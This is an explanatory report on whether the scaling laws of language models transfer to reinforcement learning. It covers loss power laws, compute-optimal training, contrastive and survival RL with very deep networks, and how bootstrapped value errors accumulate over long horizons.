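# Whether the scaling recipe of large language models transfers to reinforcement learning

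## What scaled in language modelling, and how reinforcement learning differs

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called the agent learns to act by trying things and receiving rewards for the results. RL produced superhuman play at Go in 2016, and developers now use it to train language models to solve problems in mathematics and programming. In language modelling, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a text. Language models improved steadily as developers increased the amount of text, the size of the network and the computing power together, while most RL networks stayed tiny. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that RL networks usually have two to five layers, while large language and image models have hundreds. Researchers disagree about whether the language-model recipe works for RL. They disagree partly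 about the evidence, but much of the disagreement is about what the recipe was and what "scales" means.

### The language-model recipe

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The language-model recipe combines a large corpus of text, a large network and a self-supervised objective, which is a loss whose labels come from the data itself. Developers enlarged the corpus and the network together, increased the compute as required, and kept the same objective.

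The training text for language models came mostly from the web. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained on pages linked from Reddit, keeping links with at least three karma (the site's measure of approval). The resulting corpus had 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Within two years, a single training run could use more than a trillion tokens. Such a corpus is fixed, so how well the model performs does not affect the text it is trained on next.

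The objective is next-token prediction. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and the training loss averages this over all D tokens:

L = −(1/D) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

This is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of one half after "I really like", the loss for that token is 0.69. If it gives a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The text itself supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to write the answers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist,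 even says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of modern AI consists of ways to harness what this one process yields. Perplexity is the exponential of the same loss.

Nearly all of this work used the Transformer architecture. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the network's shape hardly mattered. A very wide network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one of similar size. A planner could therefore describe the network by its parameter count N alone.

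What made all this a recipe was regularity. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss with power laws, in which multiplying a resource by a given factor always divides the loss by the same factor. When one resource is the bottleneck and the others are plentiful:

- limited by parameters, L = (N_c / N)^0.076
- limited by tokens, L = (D_c / D)^0.095
- limited by compute, L = (C_c / C)^0.050

The constants N_c, D_c and C_c come from the fit and have no deeper meaning. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, and ten times the compute lowers it by only about 11%. But the trend in compute held across eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could train small models, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, and predict the loss of a far larger model. Enlarging only the network or only the data gave diminishing returns.

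Compute ties the two together. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives the arithmetic: running the network forward costs about 2N operations per token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs twice as much again. Over D tokens, then,

C ≈ 6ND

A fixed compute budget C fixes the product of network size N and training tokens D, so a bigger network means less text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured the bigger network, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. This seems to conflict with their loss exponents, since the one for data is larger than the one for network size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger network needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

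Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. In one of them they fixed nine compute budgets, trained networks of many sizes at each, and found a valley in the loss every time, with the best size at the bottom. All three methods gave roughly equal growth, with both N and D rising about as the square root of C. Given ten times the compute, the 2020 rule would make the network 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger; the 2022 rule multiplies each by about 3.2. One of the methods also fitted the loss with a floor:

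L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from using a finite network and finite data.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction on a large model. The existing model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. They attributed the earlier error largely to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each update shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues, who also used much smaller models, had used one schedule length for every run. The losses they measured partway through were therefore higher than they would have been if the schedule had been set to end there, which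 made short training look less effective than it is.

Some of the exact numbers in these older results have held up better than others. Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. That budget excludes the cost of running the model afterwards, which Hoffmann and colleagues note is considerably lower for a smaller network, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model for longer. The broad finding that loss keeps falling as developers invest in pretraining (the next-token stage) has held up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156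 a year since. The published chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like it plotted against training compute, and without the compute figures nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from scale and how much from better methods.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he stresses that loss doesn't reflect the RL stage that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits RL with much of the difference. So RL already adds a good deal to a pretrained language model, but it's less clear whether RL has a scaling recipe of its own.

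### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

An agent starts in a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the position of a cube, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and gives a numerical reward r. The agent picks actions according to its policy π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In modern RL the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the number of decisions between the start of a task and its outcome is the horizon.

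Rewards add up to a return, usually with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for less than a hundredth of a percent. The objective, as *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) states it, is to find the θ that maximises the expected discounted return:

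J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], averaged over the rollouts that the policy π_θ itself produces

A value function estimates future return. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines V(s) as the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a, regardless of what the policy would have chosen, and the policy chooses every later action. Values at successive time steps must satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

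*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts methods by what they learn: a policy, a value function, both, or a model of the environment in which the agent can plan or practise. The main argument over scaling concerns policies and value functions.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The result behind them is a theorem that Sutton and colleagues proved in 2000, and *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum* (2019) gives a version with sampled returns. In its common working form:

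∇J(θ) = E[ Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

Gₜ is the return that followed step t, and b is a baseline, a guess at the expected return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, gives two choices of baseline: the average reward over the sampled rollouts, or a learned value function. Suppose an agent tries a task four times, succeeds once for a reward of 1, and fails three times for 0. With the average as baseline, every action in the successful attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, and every action in a failed attempt gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. Because all the actions in an attempt get the same weight, regardless of which ones affected the outcome, the gradient estimate is noisy and the agent needs many rollouts. When a learned value function supplies the baseline or otherwise guides the policy, the method is called actor-critic, with the policy network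 as the actor and the value network as the critic.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning goes after the Q-function instead, and turns the Bellman equation into a loss. In the version that Seohong Park sets out in his essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, for a single step from s to s′:

loss = [ Q_θ(s, a) − ( r + γ · maxₐ′ Q_θ̄(s′, a′) ) ]²

The part in round brackets is the target. It combines the observed reward r with an estimate from a copy of the network being trained. Using a network's own estimates as its training targets is called bootstrapping. The copy, called the target network, has parameters θ̄ and lags behind the main network so that the target doesn't jump with every update. Once the agent has a good Q-function, it takes the action with the highest value or trains an actor to do so.

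The TD loss needs only single steps (s, a, r, s′), so the agent can learn from old ones. It stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it, often reusing the same steps many times. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of updates per new step, the update-to-data ratio, as an adjustable setting with no equivalent in the language-model scaling laws. It estimates that an update takes about 10N operations per sample, against 6N for a language model, because computing the target takes extra forward passes.

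The distinction between online and offline learning is separate from the one between on-policy and off-policy methods. An online agent gathers new experience while it learns, whereas an offline agent works from a fixed dataset. On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's fresh rollouts, while off-policy methods can learn from any policy's experience. A policy gradient is on-policy because it averages over the current policy's own rollouts. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best next action, regardless of which action was taken. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists a close relative called SARSA as on-policy because its target uses the next action the policy actually chose. An agent with a replay buffer is typically online and off-policy. Offline learning has to be off-policy, since the agent can't gather fresh experience. Reusing data is very attractive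 in practice. Park mentions a robot dog that learned to walk from scratch, in the real world, in 20 minutes.

### Five differences

The cross-entropy loss averages over a fixed corpus, so the parameters θ do not affect which text the model trains on. The RL objective averages over rollouts that π_θ generates, so each policy update also changes the data. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, take this coupling as a reason to expect that RL may follow different scaling laws from language modelling, if it follows any. The coupling also affects the choice of batch size. For the largest language models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, the best batch size was one to two million tokens. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) argues that RL practitioners do better with modest batches while the policy is still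 changing fast, because a large batch ties the agent to experience that will soon be out of date.

A language model's training targets are fixed. If the corpus has "chocolate" after "I really like", the target is "chocolate" on every pass. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the target changes during training because it is computed partly from the network's own predictions. Early in training those predictions are mostly wrong, but the network still trains towards them. Rybkin and colleagues link the shifting targets to plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things as training goes on. Bootstrapping causes this shift, so RL methods that don't bootstrap avoid it. A policy gradient with sampled returns, for example, uses outcomes that actually happened, though they are noisy.

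A language model gets about a thousand corrections from a passage of 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning can provide much less feedback. In the goal-reaching benchmark that Wang and colleagues use, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the reward is 1 when the agent is near its goal and 0 otherwise. If the agent never gets near the goal, every return is 0, so the average baseline is also 0 and the policy-gradient update is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues think it makes sense, at first glance, that large RL networks are hard to train with so little feedback per parameter. Researchers disagree about how much information a reward carries, and some tasks give a nonzero reward at every step.

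The cross-entropy loss used to train language models has a meaning in information theory and falls gradually. In reinforcement learning, the task's designer chooses the rewards by judgment, and Zheng and colleagues observe that their size need not track learning at all. A game might give no reward for the first ten skills and a very large one for the eleventh. When DeepSeek's researchers tuned language models, they could count any setting within 0.25% of the lowest loss as near-optimal. Zheng and colleagues saw no sensible way to set such a threshold for returns, so they resampled repeated runs instead.

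The contrast is a little unfair to RL because it compares a training loss with a final score. Language models have also gained some abilities abruptly at a certain size, while their loss declined smoothly. But language modelling has an intermediate quantity that moves smoothly and also tracks what people care about, which RL mostly lacks. Raschka finds it fascinating that next-token loss still does both.

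A language model learns from text in which people have already done the hard part. If the corpus contains a proof, the model gets the correct next line at every step, including lines it would never have found. An RL agent that starts from scratch sees a good solution only after it has found one by trial and error. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the agents receive no demonstrations, so they have to discover how to walk before they can learn to walk well. More compute lets a language model train on more text, but it may only give an RL agent more of the same failed attempts.

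Few RL methods face all five difficulties in full. Offline RL learns from a fixed dataset, so the agent doesn't have to explore, but the training targets usually still move. Policy gradients avoid bootstrapped targets but constantly need new rollouts. When the agent is a pretrained language model, it has already learned from a large amount of text before it receives its first reward. Whether RL resembles language modelling therefore depends on the kind of RL.

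### Three meanings of "scales"

The modest claim is that an agent performs better with more layers, data or compute. Wang and colleagues claim this for network depth, reporting gains of 2 to 50 times on their tasks.

Rybkin and colleagues also require scaling to be predictable, meaning that small runs should forecast the result of a large one before anybody pays for it. Zheng and colleagues likewise see prediction as the main value of a scaling law. Performance can rise without being predictable. Wang and colleagues report sudden jumps at particular network depths, 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another, and a developer who had tested only shallower networks would have had little warning.

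The most demanding meaning of scalability is about task difficulty. Park counts an algorithm as scalable if more data, compute and time let it solve harder tasks with longer horizons. He calls this "depth" and distinguishes it from "width", one model's ability to handle more tasks that are no harder. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for offline RL, under which a truly scalable algorithm should solve any problem, however complex, given enough data, compute and network capacity.

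The sections ahead use all three meanings but keep them separate, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Rybkin and colleagues titled their paper *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, and within months Park wrote that Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, is not yet scalable. Sergey Levine and Aviral Kumar co-authored both the Rybkin paper and the experiments on which Park's essay is based. The two claims are compatible, because the Rybkin paper shows that small runs on standard benchmarks can predict how much data and compute a given score will take, while Park's complaint is that on much longer tasks no amount of either was enough.

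## The view that reinforcement learning scales once its objective is self-supervised

Park's complaint about long tasks concerns agents that learn values by bootstrapping, which Wang and colleagues do not use. They argue that an RL agent can have a self-supervised objective of its own and that, with this objective, plenty of experience and a network that stays stable when deep, a larger network improves performance much as it did in language modelling. They therefore see a false choice in the common view that large AI systems should do most of their learning by self-supervision and use RL only to fine-tune the result, a view they trace to a 2016 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. D'Oleire Uquillas reports in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning* that the paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

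### How contrastive RL works

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for training an agent to reach a goal g, such as a spot in a maze or a target position for a cube, without hand-written rewards or demonstrations. The agent's policy π(a|s, g) takes the goal as an extra input. The critic learns to recognise which later states follow from which actions, and the actor picks the action whose likely future best matches the goal.

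For each training pair, the learner takes a stored step (s, a), draws a random delay, and uses the state the agent occupied that many steps later as the positive goal. Each extra step of delay is γ times as likely as the one before, so with γ = 0.99 the average delay is about 100 steps. The negatives are the goals of the other steps in the batch, which come from different trajectories. In a batch of 512, each step has one positive goal and 511 negatives.

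If a robot heads for the far end of a maze and gets stuck in a corner, it learns nothing from a reward given only for arriving. Contrastive RL instead uses the attempt as a correct example of how to reach that corner. Wang and colleagues compare this dense feedback with that of next-token prediction.

The critic consists of two networks. One turns the state and action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the other does the same for the goal, ψ(g). The score of a pair is high when the two lists are close:

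f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

The training loss, called InfoNCE, averages over the B steps in a batch:

L = −(1/B) · Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss of language modelling, with the goals in the batch in place of the vocabulary. If a step's own goal is at distance 1 and two wrong goals are at distances 3 and 4, the fraction in square brackets is 0.84 and the loss for that step is 0.17.

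Wang and colleagues print the score without the minus sign, as do Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, whose code Wang and colleagues build on. This must be a mistake, because with a plus sign the distances in the example would give a fraction of 0.04 and a loss of 3.35. Training would then push matching pairs apart, and an actor that maximises the score would move away from its goal. Elsewhere in their paper, Bortkiewicz and colleagues list negative distances among the scores they compare. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) use the same code in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* and include the minus sign.

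Why should a classifier of this kind be any use for choosing actions? Eysenbach and colleagues prove the key result for a close relative of InfoNCE, in which the critic labels each pair as real or random. The best possible critic gives

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | s, a) is the chance of finding the agent at g after it takes action a in state s, with later arrivals discounted, and p(g) is how common g is in the data. For a fixed goal, p(g) is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. p(g | s, a) is also the Q-function for a reward equal to the chance (scaled by 1 − γ) of arriving at the goal on the next step. The classifier is therefore a value function, trained without rewards or targets built from its own estimates.

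InfoNCE as written above compares goals for a given step, so adding the same number to all of a step's scores leaves the loss unchanged. That number could differ between actions and make their ranking wrong. Bortkiewicz and colleagues correct this by adding a second term, which compares the steps in the batch to identify the one that led to a given goal. The settings of Wang and colleagues include a small penalty on each step's pooled scores, which also fixes the number.

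The actor takes a state and a goal, proposes an action, and adjusts its parameters to raise the critic's score for that action. A bonus for randomness keeps it trying different actions. The agent then gathers more experience with the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. The critic always lags a little behind the newest policy, because it estimates where the mixture of past policies in the buffer would end up, and the newest policy may do better.

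Contrastive RL removes two of the five differences between RL and language modelling, the moving targets and the scarcity of feedback. The policy still changes its own data, and the agent still has to come across good behaviour by chance before it can learn from it. With this method, a designer can ask for any task that amounts to reaching a state, but a task like "walk there without wasting energy" is hard to express that way.

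### What deeper networks achieved

The experiments run in JaxGCRL, the benchmark and codebase of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, which runs the physics simulation and the training on one graphics processor. Ten million steps take about ten minutes, up to 22 times faster than the original contrastive RL code. In the ten tasks, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid walks to a target, sometimes through a maze, or a robot arm moves an object. The score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

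Depth here means the number of fully connected layers. Wang and colleagues arrange the layers in blocks of four with a residual connection around each block, so that a block adds a correction to its input and can pass the input through unchanged if no correction is needed. They follow each layer with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard range, and then a smooth activation function called Swish. Removing the normalisation or replacing Swish with the more common ReLU made deep networks perform much worse. Depth alone didn't work either. According to notes to an interview with the team, Latent Space's *[NeurIPS Best Paper] 1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, doubling the depth first made results worse, but doubling it again with residual connections and layer normalisation made performance improve sharply in one environment.

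With actor and critic deepened together from 4 layers to 64, the scores changed as follows:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4× |
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× |
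| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 5 times in manipulation, over 20 times in long mazes and over 50 times with humanoids. These multiples make the results on the hardest tasks look better than they are, because shallow networks score close to zero there. After a thousandfold gain in Humanoid Big Maze, the robot is still near its goal for less than 6% of the episode. The plain Humanoid result is more impressive, because the robot's time near its goal rises from almost none to about two thirds of the episode.

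Performance jumps at certain network depths, which Wang and colleagues call critical depths, and the agents' behaviour changes there too. A humanoid with a 4-layer network falls over or throws itself at the target, while one with 16 layers walks there upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer humanoid struggles with the wall and collapses. At 256 layers, it learns to fold forward and launch itself over the wall, or to sit on the wall and wriggle across.

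Wang and colleagues found that the U-Maze score kept rising up to 1,024 layers, but performance on Humanoid Big Maze levelled off, so the evidence for the headline figure of 1,000 layers comes from one maze. In the largest U-Maze runs, the actor's loss exploded at the start, so they held the actor at 512 layers and gave the full depth only to the critic's two networks.

Earlier researchers had enlarged RL networks mainly by widening them, and width helps here too. But in all three environments that the team compared, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat every wider 4-layer network, including one with 2,048 units per layer on Humanoid. Increasing depth also adds fewer parameters than increasing width by the same factor. One sentence in the paper reverses this relationship, describing parameter count as linear in width and quadratic in depth. A layer with w inputs and w outputs has about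 w² weights, so L such layers have about L·w². Doubling the depth therefore doubles the count, while doubling the width quadruples it. The paper's next example is consistent with this, with about 35 million parameters for 4 layers of 2,048 units and about 2 million for 32 layers of 256. Latent Space also gives the correct relationship. Fewer parameters don't necessarily mean faster training, because a processor can compute the units of one layer in parallel but has to compute the layers in order.

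Deepening the critic mattered more on Humanoid and Arm Push Easy, while deepening the actor mattered more in Ant Big Maze. The benefit from a deeper actor contrasts with earlier work, which had found that a larger actor reduced performance.

Batch size behaved similarly. On Humanoid, a larger batch made little difference to a 4-layer network, but the benefit grew as the team deepened the network to 64 layers. In contrastive RL, a larger batch also adds wrong goals that the critic must tell apart from the right one. This makes the classification harder, and plausibly only a large network can benefit from the harder problem. Wang and colleagues suspect that the small networks usual in RL have hidden the value of large batches. This doesn't quite answer the worry that large batches tie an agent to outdated experience, but it gives another reason why RL practitioners have preferred small batches.

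### Why depth helped

A deeper agent might do better because it explores more and so finds better data, or because it learns more from the same data. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects by training three networks side by side. A collector acted in the environment and filled a shared buffer, while a deep learner and a shallow learner trained only on that buffer. With a deep collector, the deep learner clearly beat the shallow one in all three environments tested, so capacity matters even when the data are identical. With a 4-layer collector, both learners did about equally badly, because extra capacity couldn't make up for data that hardly covered the task.

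The gains can be so abrupt partly because the policy collects the data it learns from. A slightly better policy reaches new parts of the maze, and what the network learns there lets it go further, but shallow agents may never start this loop.

Another experiment tested whether deep networks can combine pieces of experience. In a modified Ant U-Maze, the agent trained only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, and the team then tested it on goals up to 6 units away, around the bend. The 4-layer network managed only the easiest goal, 4 units away, while the 16-layer network did moderately well and the 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest goal. The team calls this partial stitching. Long tasks require this kind of generalisation because no agent can practise every combination of start and destination.

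The critic's scores also differ with depth. In the U4-Maze, where the ant must first walk away from its goal to get around a wall, the 4-layer critic scored positions by roughly their straight-line distance to the goal and gave high values to spots just across the wall. The 64-layer critic had learned something like a map of the maze, and its high values followed the corridor.

### Where the gains stop

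Depth did little for contrastive RL in the offline setting. On OGBench, a standard offline benchmark, performance fell drastically between 4 and 64 layers in two of three environments and rose slightly in the third. Even with only the critic deepened and its final layers started from very small weights, 4-layer networks often performed best. In the collector experiment, by contrast, a deep learner did benefit from data it hadn't gathered. One difference is that the collector kept refreshing the buffer as it improved, whereas an offline dataset never changes, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the different results. The poor offline results seriously limit attempts to copy the language-model recipe, which trains on a fixed corpus. More data may not be enough, because in the experiments of Park, Frans and colleagues contrastive RL stayed well short of full success on the hardest offline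 tasks even with a billion steps.

Deeper networks also take longer to train. On Humanoid, a run took 1.5 hours with 4 layers and 11 hours with 64. In one series of Humanoid U-Maze runs, the time rose from 3.2 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024.

Scaled contrastive RL beat every baseline in 8 of 10 tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where SAC (soft actor-critic), a shallow TD method, did as well or better. SAC finished its Humanoid U-Maze run in 3 hours, while the 64-layer contrastive agent took 47. Depth improved contrastive RL's results by 50 times or more on the three humanoid tasks, but in the two mazes this at best brought it level with a small network trained another way. In 7 of the 10 tasks, however, the deep agent passed SAC's final score in less time than SAC needed to finish. SAC and the other TD baselines gained nothing from going beyond four layers.

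All of these experiments ran in simulators, where the agent receives joint angles and positions directly, not camera images. Wang and colleagues also note that their tasks use subgoals during training, which give the agent easier targets on the way to the hard ones. They leave open whether depth would help an agent that had only one distant goal, but they point out that performance on Arm Binpick Hard, which comes close to that setting, still improved with depth.

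### Whether depth makes up for other shortcomings

Four papers from 2026 changed something other than depth and recovered much of what depth had bought.

The simplest change is to give the critic several actions at once. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single action in φ(s, a) with a chunk of three consecutive actions and has the actor output three actions to carry out in a row. Across 11 online JaxGCRL tasks, success rates were on average 93% higher than with the ordinary method. In Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network with chunks matched a 16-layer network without them. Two of the researchers, Eysenbach and Bortkiewicz, also worked on the 1,000-layer paper.

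Their explanation is that a goal 100 steps ahead depends heavily on where the agent is now and hardly at all on what it does in the next fraction of a second. Korniak and colleagues measured this on an offline task with a robot arm and a cube by counting how often the critic could pick the true future out of a batch. Knowing one action added about 4.5 percentage points over knowing the state alone, and knowing 30 actions added about 9.5. The actor can use only this added information, because it compares actions from the same state. In practice, success peaked with chunks of five actions and fell to near zero at 30, since choosing 30 good actions at once is hard. Online, the agent also had to carry out the full chunk. When it reconsidered after every step, it did worse than ordinary contrastive RL, so better information doesn't fully explain the gain.

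If the useful signal in the critic's training is that faint, a deep network may help partly by extracting it, whereas chunks make the signal stronger to begin with. But this can't account for all of the gain from depth. On Humanoid, Korniak and colleagues tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found that the advantage of chunks persisted as the network deepened. They conclude that depth is no substitute for chunks. On that task, chunks don't seem to replace depth either, at least up to 16 layers.

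Swaminathan and colleagues changed the actor's input. The actor normally gets the goal as raw coordinates, which in a maze may point straight through a wall, even though the critic has already learned something about the route around it. They instead gave the actor the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's embedding space, and during training they aimed the agent at promising places it had already visited. Average success rose in seven of nine tasks with the depth unchanged. In one pushing task it rose from 4.4% to 55.4%, while an ordinary actor widened to the same number of parameters reached only 4.7%. The method did worse on a task where the ant pushes a ball, and with five runs per task, some of the other differences are within the noise. The pushing results are too large to be noise, and they suggest that a deep actor partly relearns what the critic has already learned.

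Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ANCRe*, question whether standard residual networks, in which each block receives the sum of everything before it, use their depth well. Their method instead gives each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights that sum to one. On four of the tasks from the 1,000-layer study, a 16-layer network with these connections matched or beat an ordinary 64-layer one. In language-model tests, the method added less than 1% to computation and reached a given perplexity in about a third fewer training iterations. Poor use of depth is therefore not specific to RL, and the extra 48 layers probably helped partly by making training easier, rather than because the tasks needed a more complicated function.

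The most direct challenge comes from a different objective. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, argue that InfoNCE spreads embeddings out evenly and so pushes apart states that ought to sit close together, which hurts on long routes. Their critic predicts when the agent will arrive. For each future step t it estimates the hazard, the probability of reaching the goal at t given that the agent hasn't reached it earlier. If the hazard is 0.1 at every step, the chance of still being on the way after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The value of an action is then

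Q(s, a) = −Σ γᵗ · Pr(T > t)

where T is the arrival time, so quick arrivals score best. The labels come from what happened in stored trajectories. An attempt that ended after 300 steps without reaching the goal still counts, as evidence that T was more than 300. Like contrastive RL, this is classification on the agent's own data, with no bootstrapping.

Survival RL with 32 layers beat 64-layer contrastive RL by a wide margin in 7 of 12 tasks and performed about as well in most of the others. In the ant mazes it spent about 800 of 1,000 steps at the goal, which is close to the best possible because walking there takes around 200. When the dimensions of Ant Big Maze were quadrupled and both methods were given a billion steps of experience, Survival RL's success rate stayed above 80% while contrastive RL's fell below 30%. Contrastive RL did better on Arm Push Hard, because the Survival RL agent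 rarely touched the cube and so never learned to move it.

Rewarding only early arrival made the humanoid lunge at its target and fall over, so it reached 100% success but spent almost no time at the goal. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues fixed this by counting an arrival only after the agent had stayed at the goal for several steps, and they chose the number of steps to suit the task.

Survival RL supports Wang and colleagues' broader thesis because it is a second self-supervised objective that improves with depth. Without the patch, the humanoid's success rate rose from under 40% at 4 layers to 100% at 32. The results are less favorable to contrastive RL in particular, and to the idea that critical depth depends only on the task. On Arm Push Easy, Survival RL came close to the best possible score with 4 layers, where contrastive RL needed 16. The depth at which a task becomes solvable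 also depends on the objective, the networks' input and how the layers connect, so a curve measured for one version of the algorithm is a poor guide to the next.

It is unknown whether a shallow network with the improvements could also learn the more spectacular behaviours, since none of these papers tested one on, for example, vaulting the wall in Humanoid U-Maze, which took 256 layers. The networks are also small compared with language models. At a width of 256, even 1,024 layers have roughly 67 million weights, while the largest model in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study had 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics processor and list the effect of enlarging depth, width and batch size together as an open question.

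## The view that bootstrapped value learning does not scale to long tasks

Contrastive RL never trains on its own estimates. Seohong Park, an RL researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks such methods might eventually scale better than the more common ones that bootstrap. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, he argues that Q-learning and related methods break down on tasks that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and that more data and larger networks do not fix this. Park works mainly on off-policy RL, and he wrote the essay as a call for better algorithms.

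### How errors build up along the horizon

Next-token targets come from real text, so over a large corpus they have the right distribution no matter how bad the network is. A TD target contains the network's current error, so it is biased, meaning wrong on average. More samples average out noise but do not remove this bias.

One biased target would do little harm, but TD learning chains them together. Suppose that a task takes H steps, that there is no discounting, and that the network overshoots by e every time it fits a target. At the last step the target is a real reward, so the estimate is off by e. One step earlier, the target already contains that e, and fitting it adds another, which makes 2e. Continuing back to the start gives

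error at the start ≈ H · e

An n-step return replaces the single reward in the target with the next n recorded rewards and bootstraps only after that:

target = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a)

With n-step returns, the value estimate passes through the network once every n steps. If each backup adds an error of e, the error at the start of a task of H steps is about (H/n) · e. For a task of 4,096 steps, one-step TD learning needs a chain of 4,096 backups, and 64-step returns need 64. If e is 0.01, the error at the start is about 41 with one-step TD learning and 0.64 with 64-step returns.

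This derivation assumes that the errors all have the same sign. If they were independent and as often too high as too low, they would partly cancel, and their sum would grow only with the square root of H, to 64e instead of 4,096e. The maximum in the target works against this cancellation because it favors actions that the network overrates. Jeon and Lee (2026) likewise note in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* that repeated backups pass an overestimate along and can amplify it.

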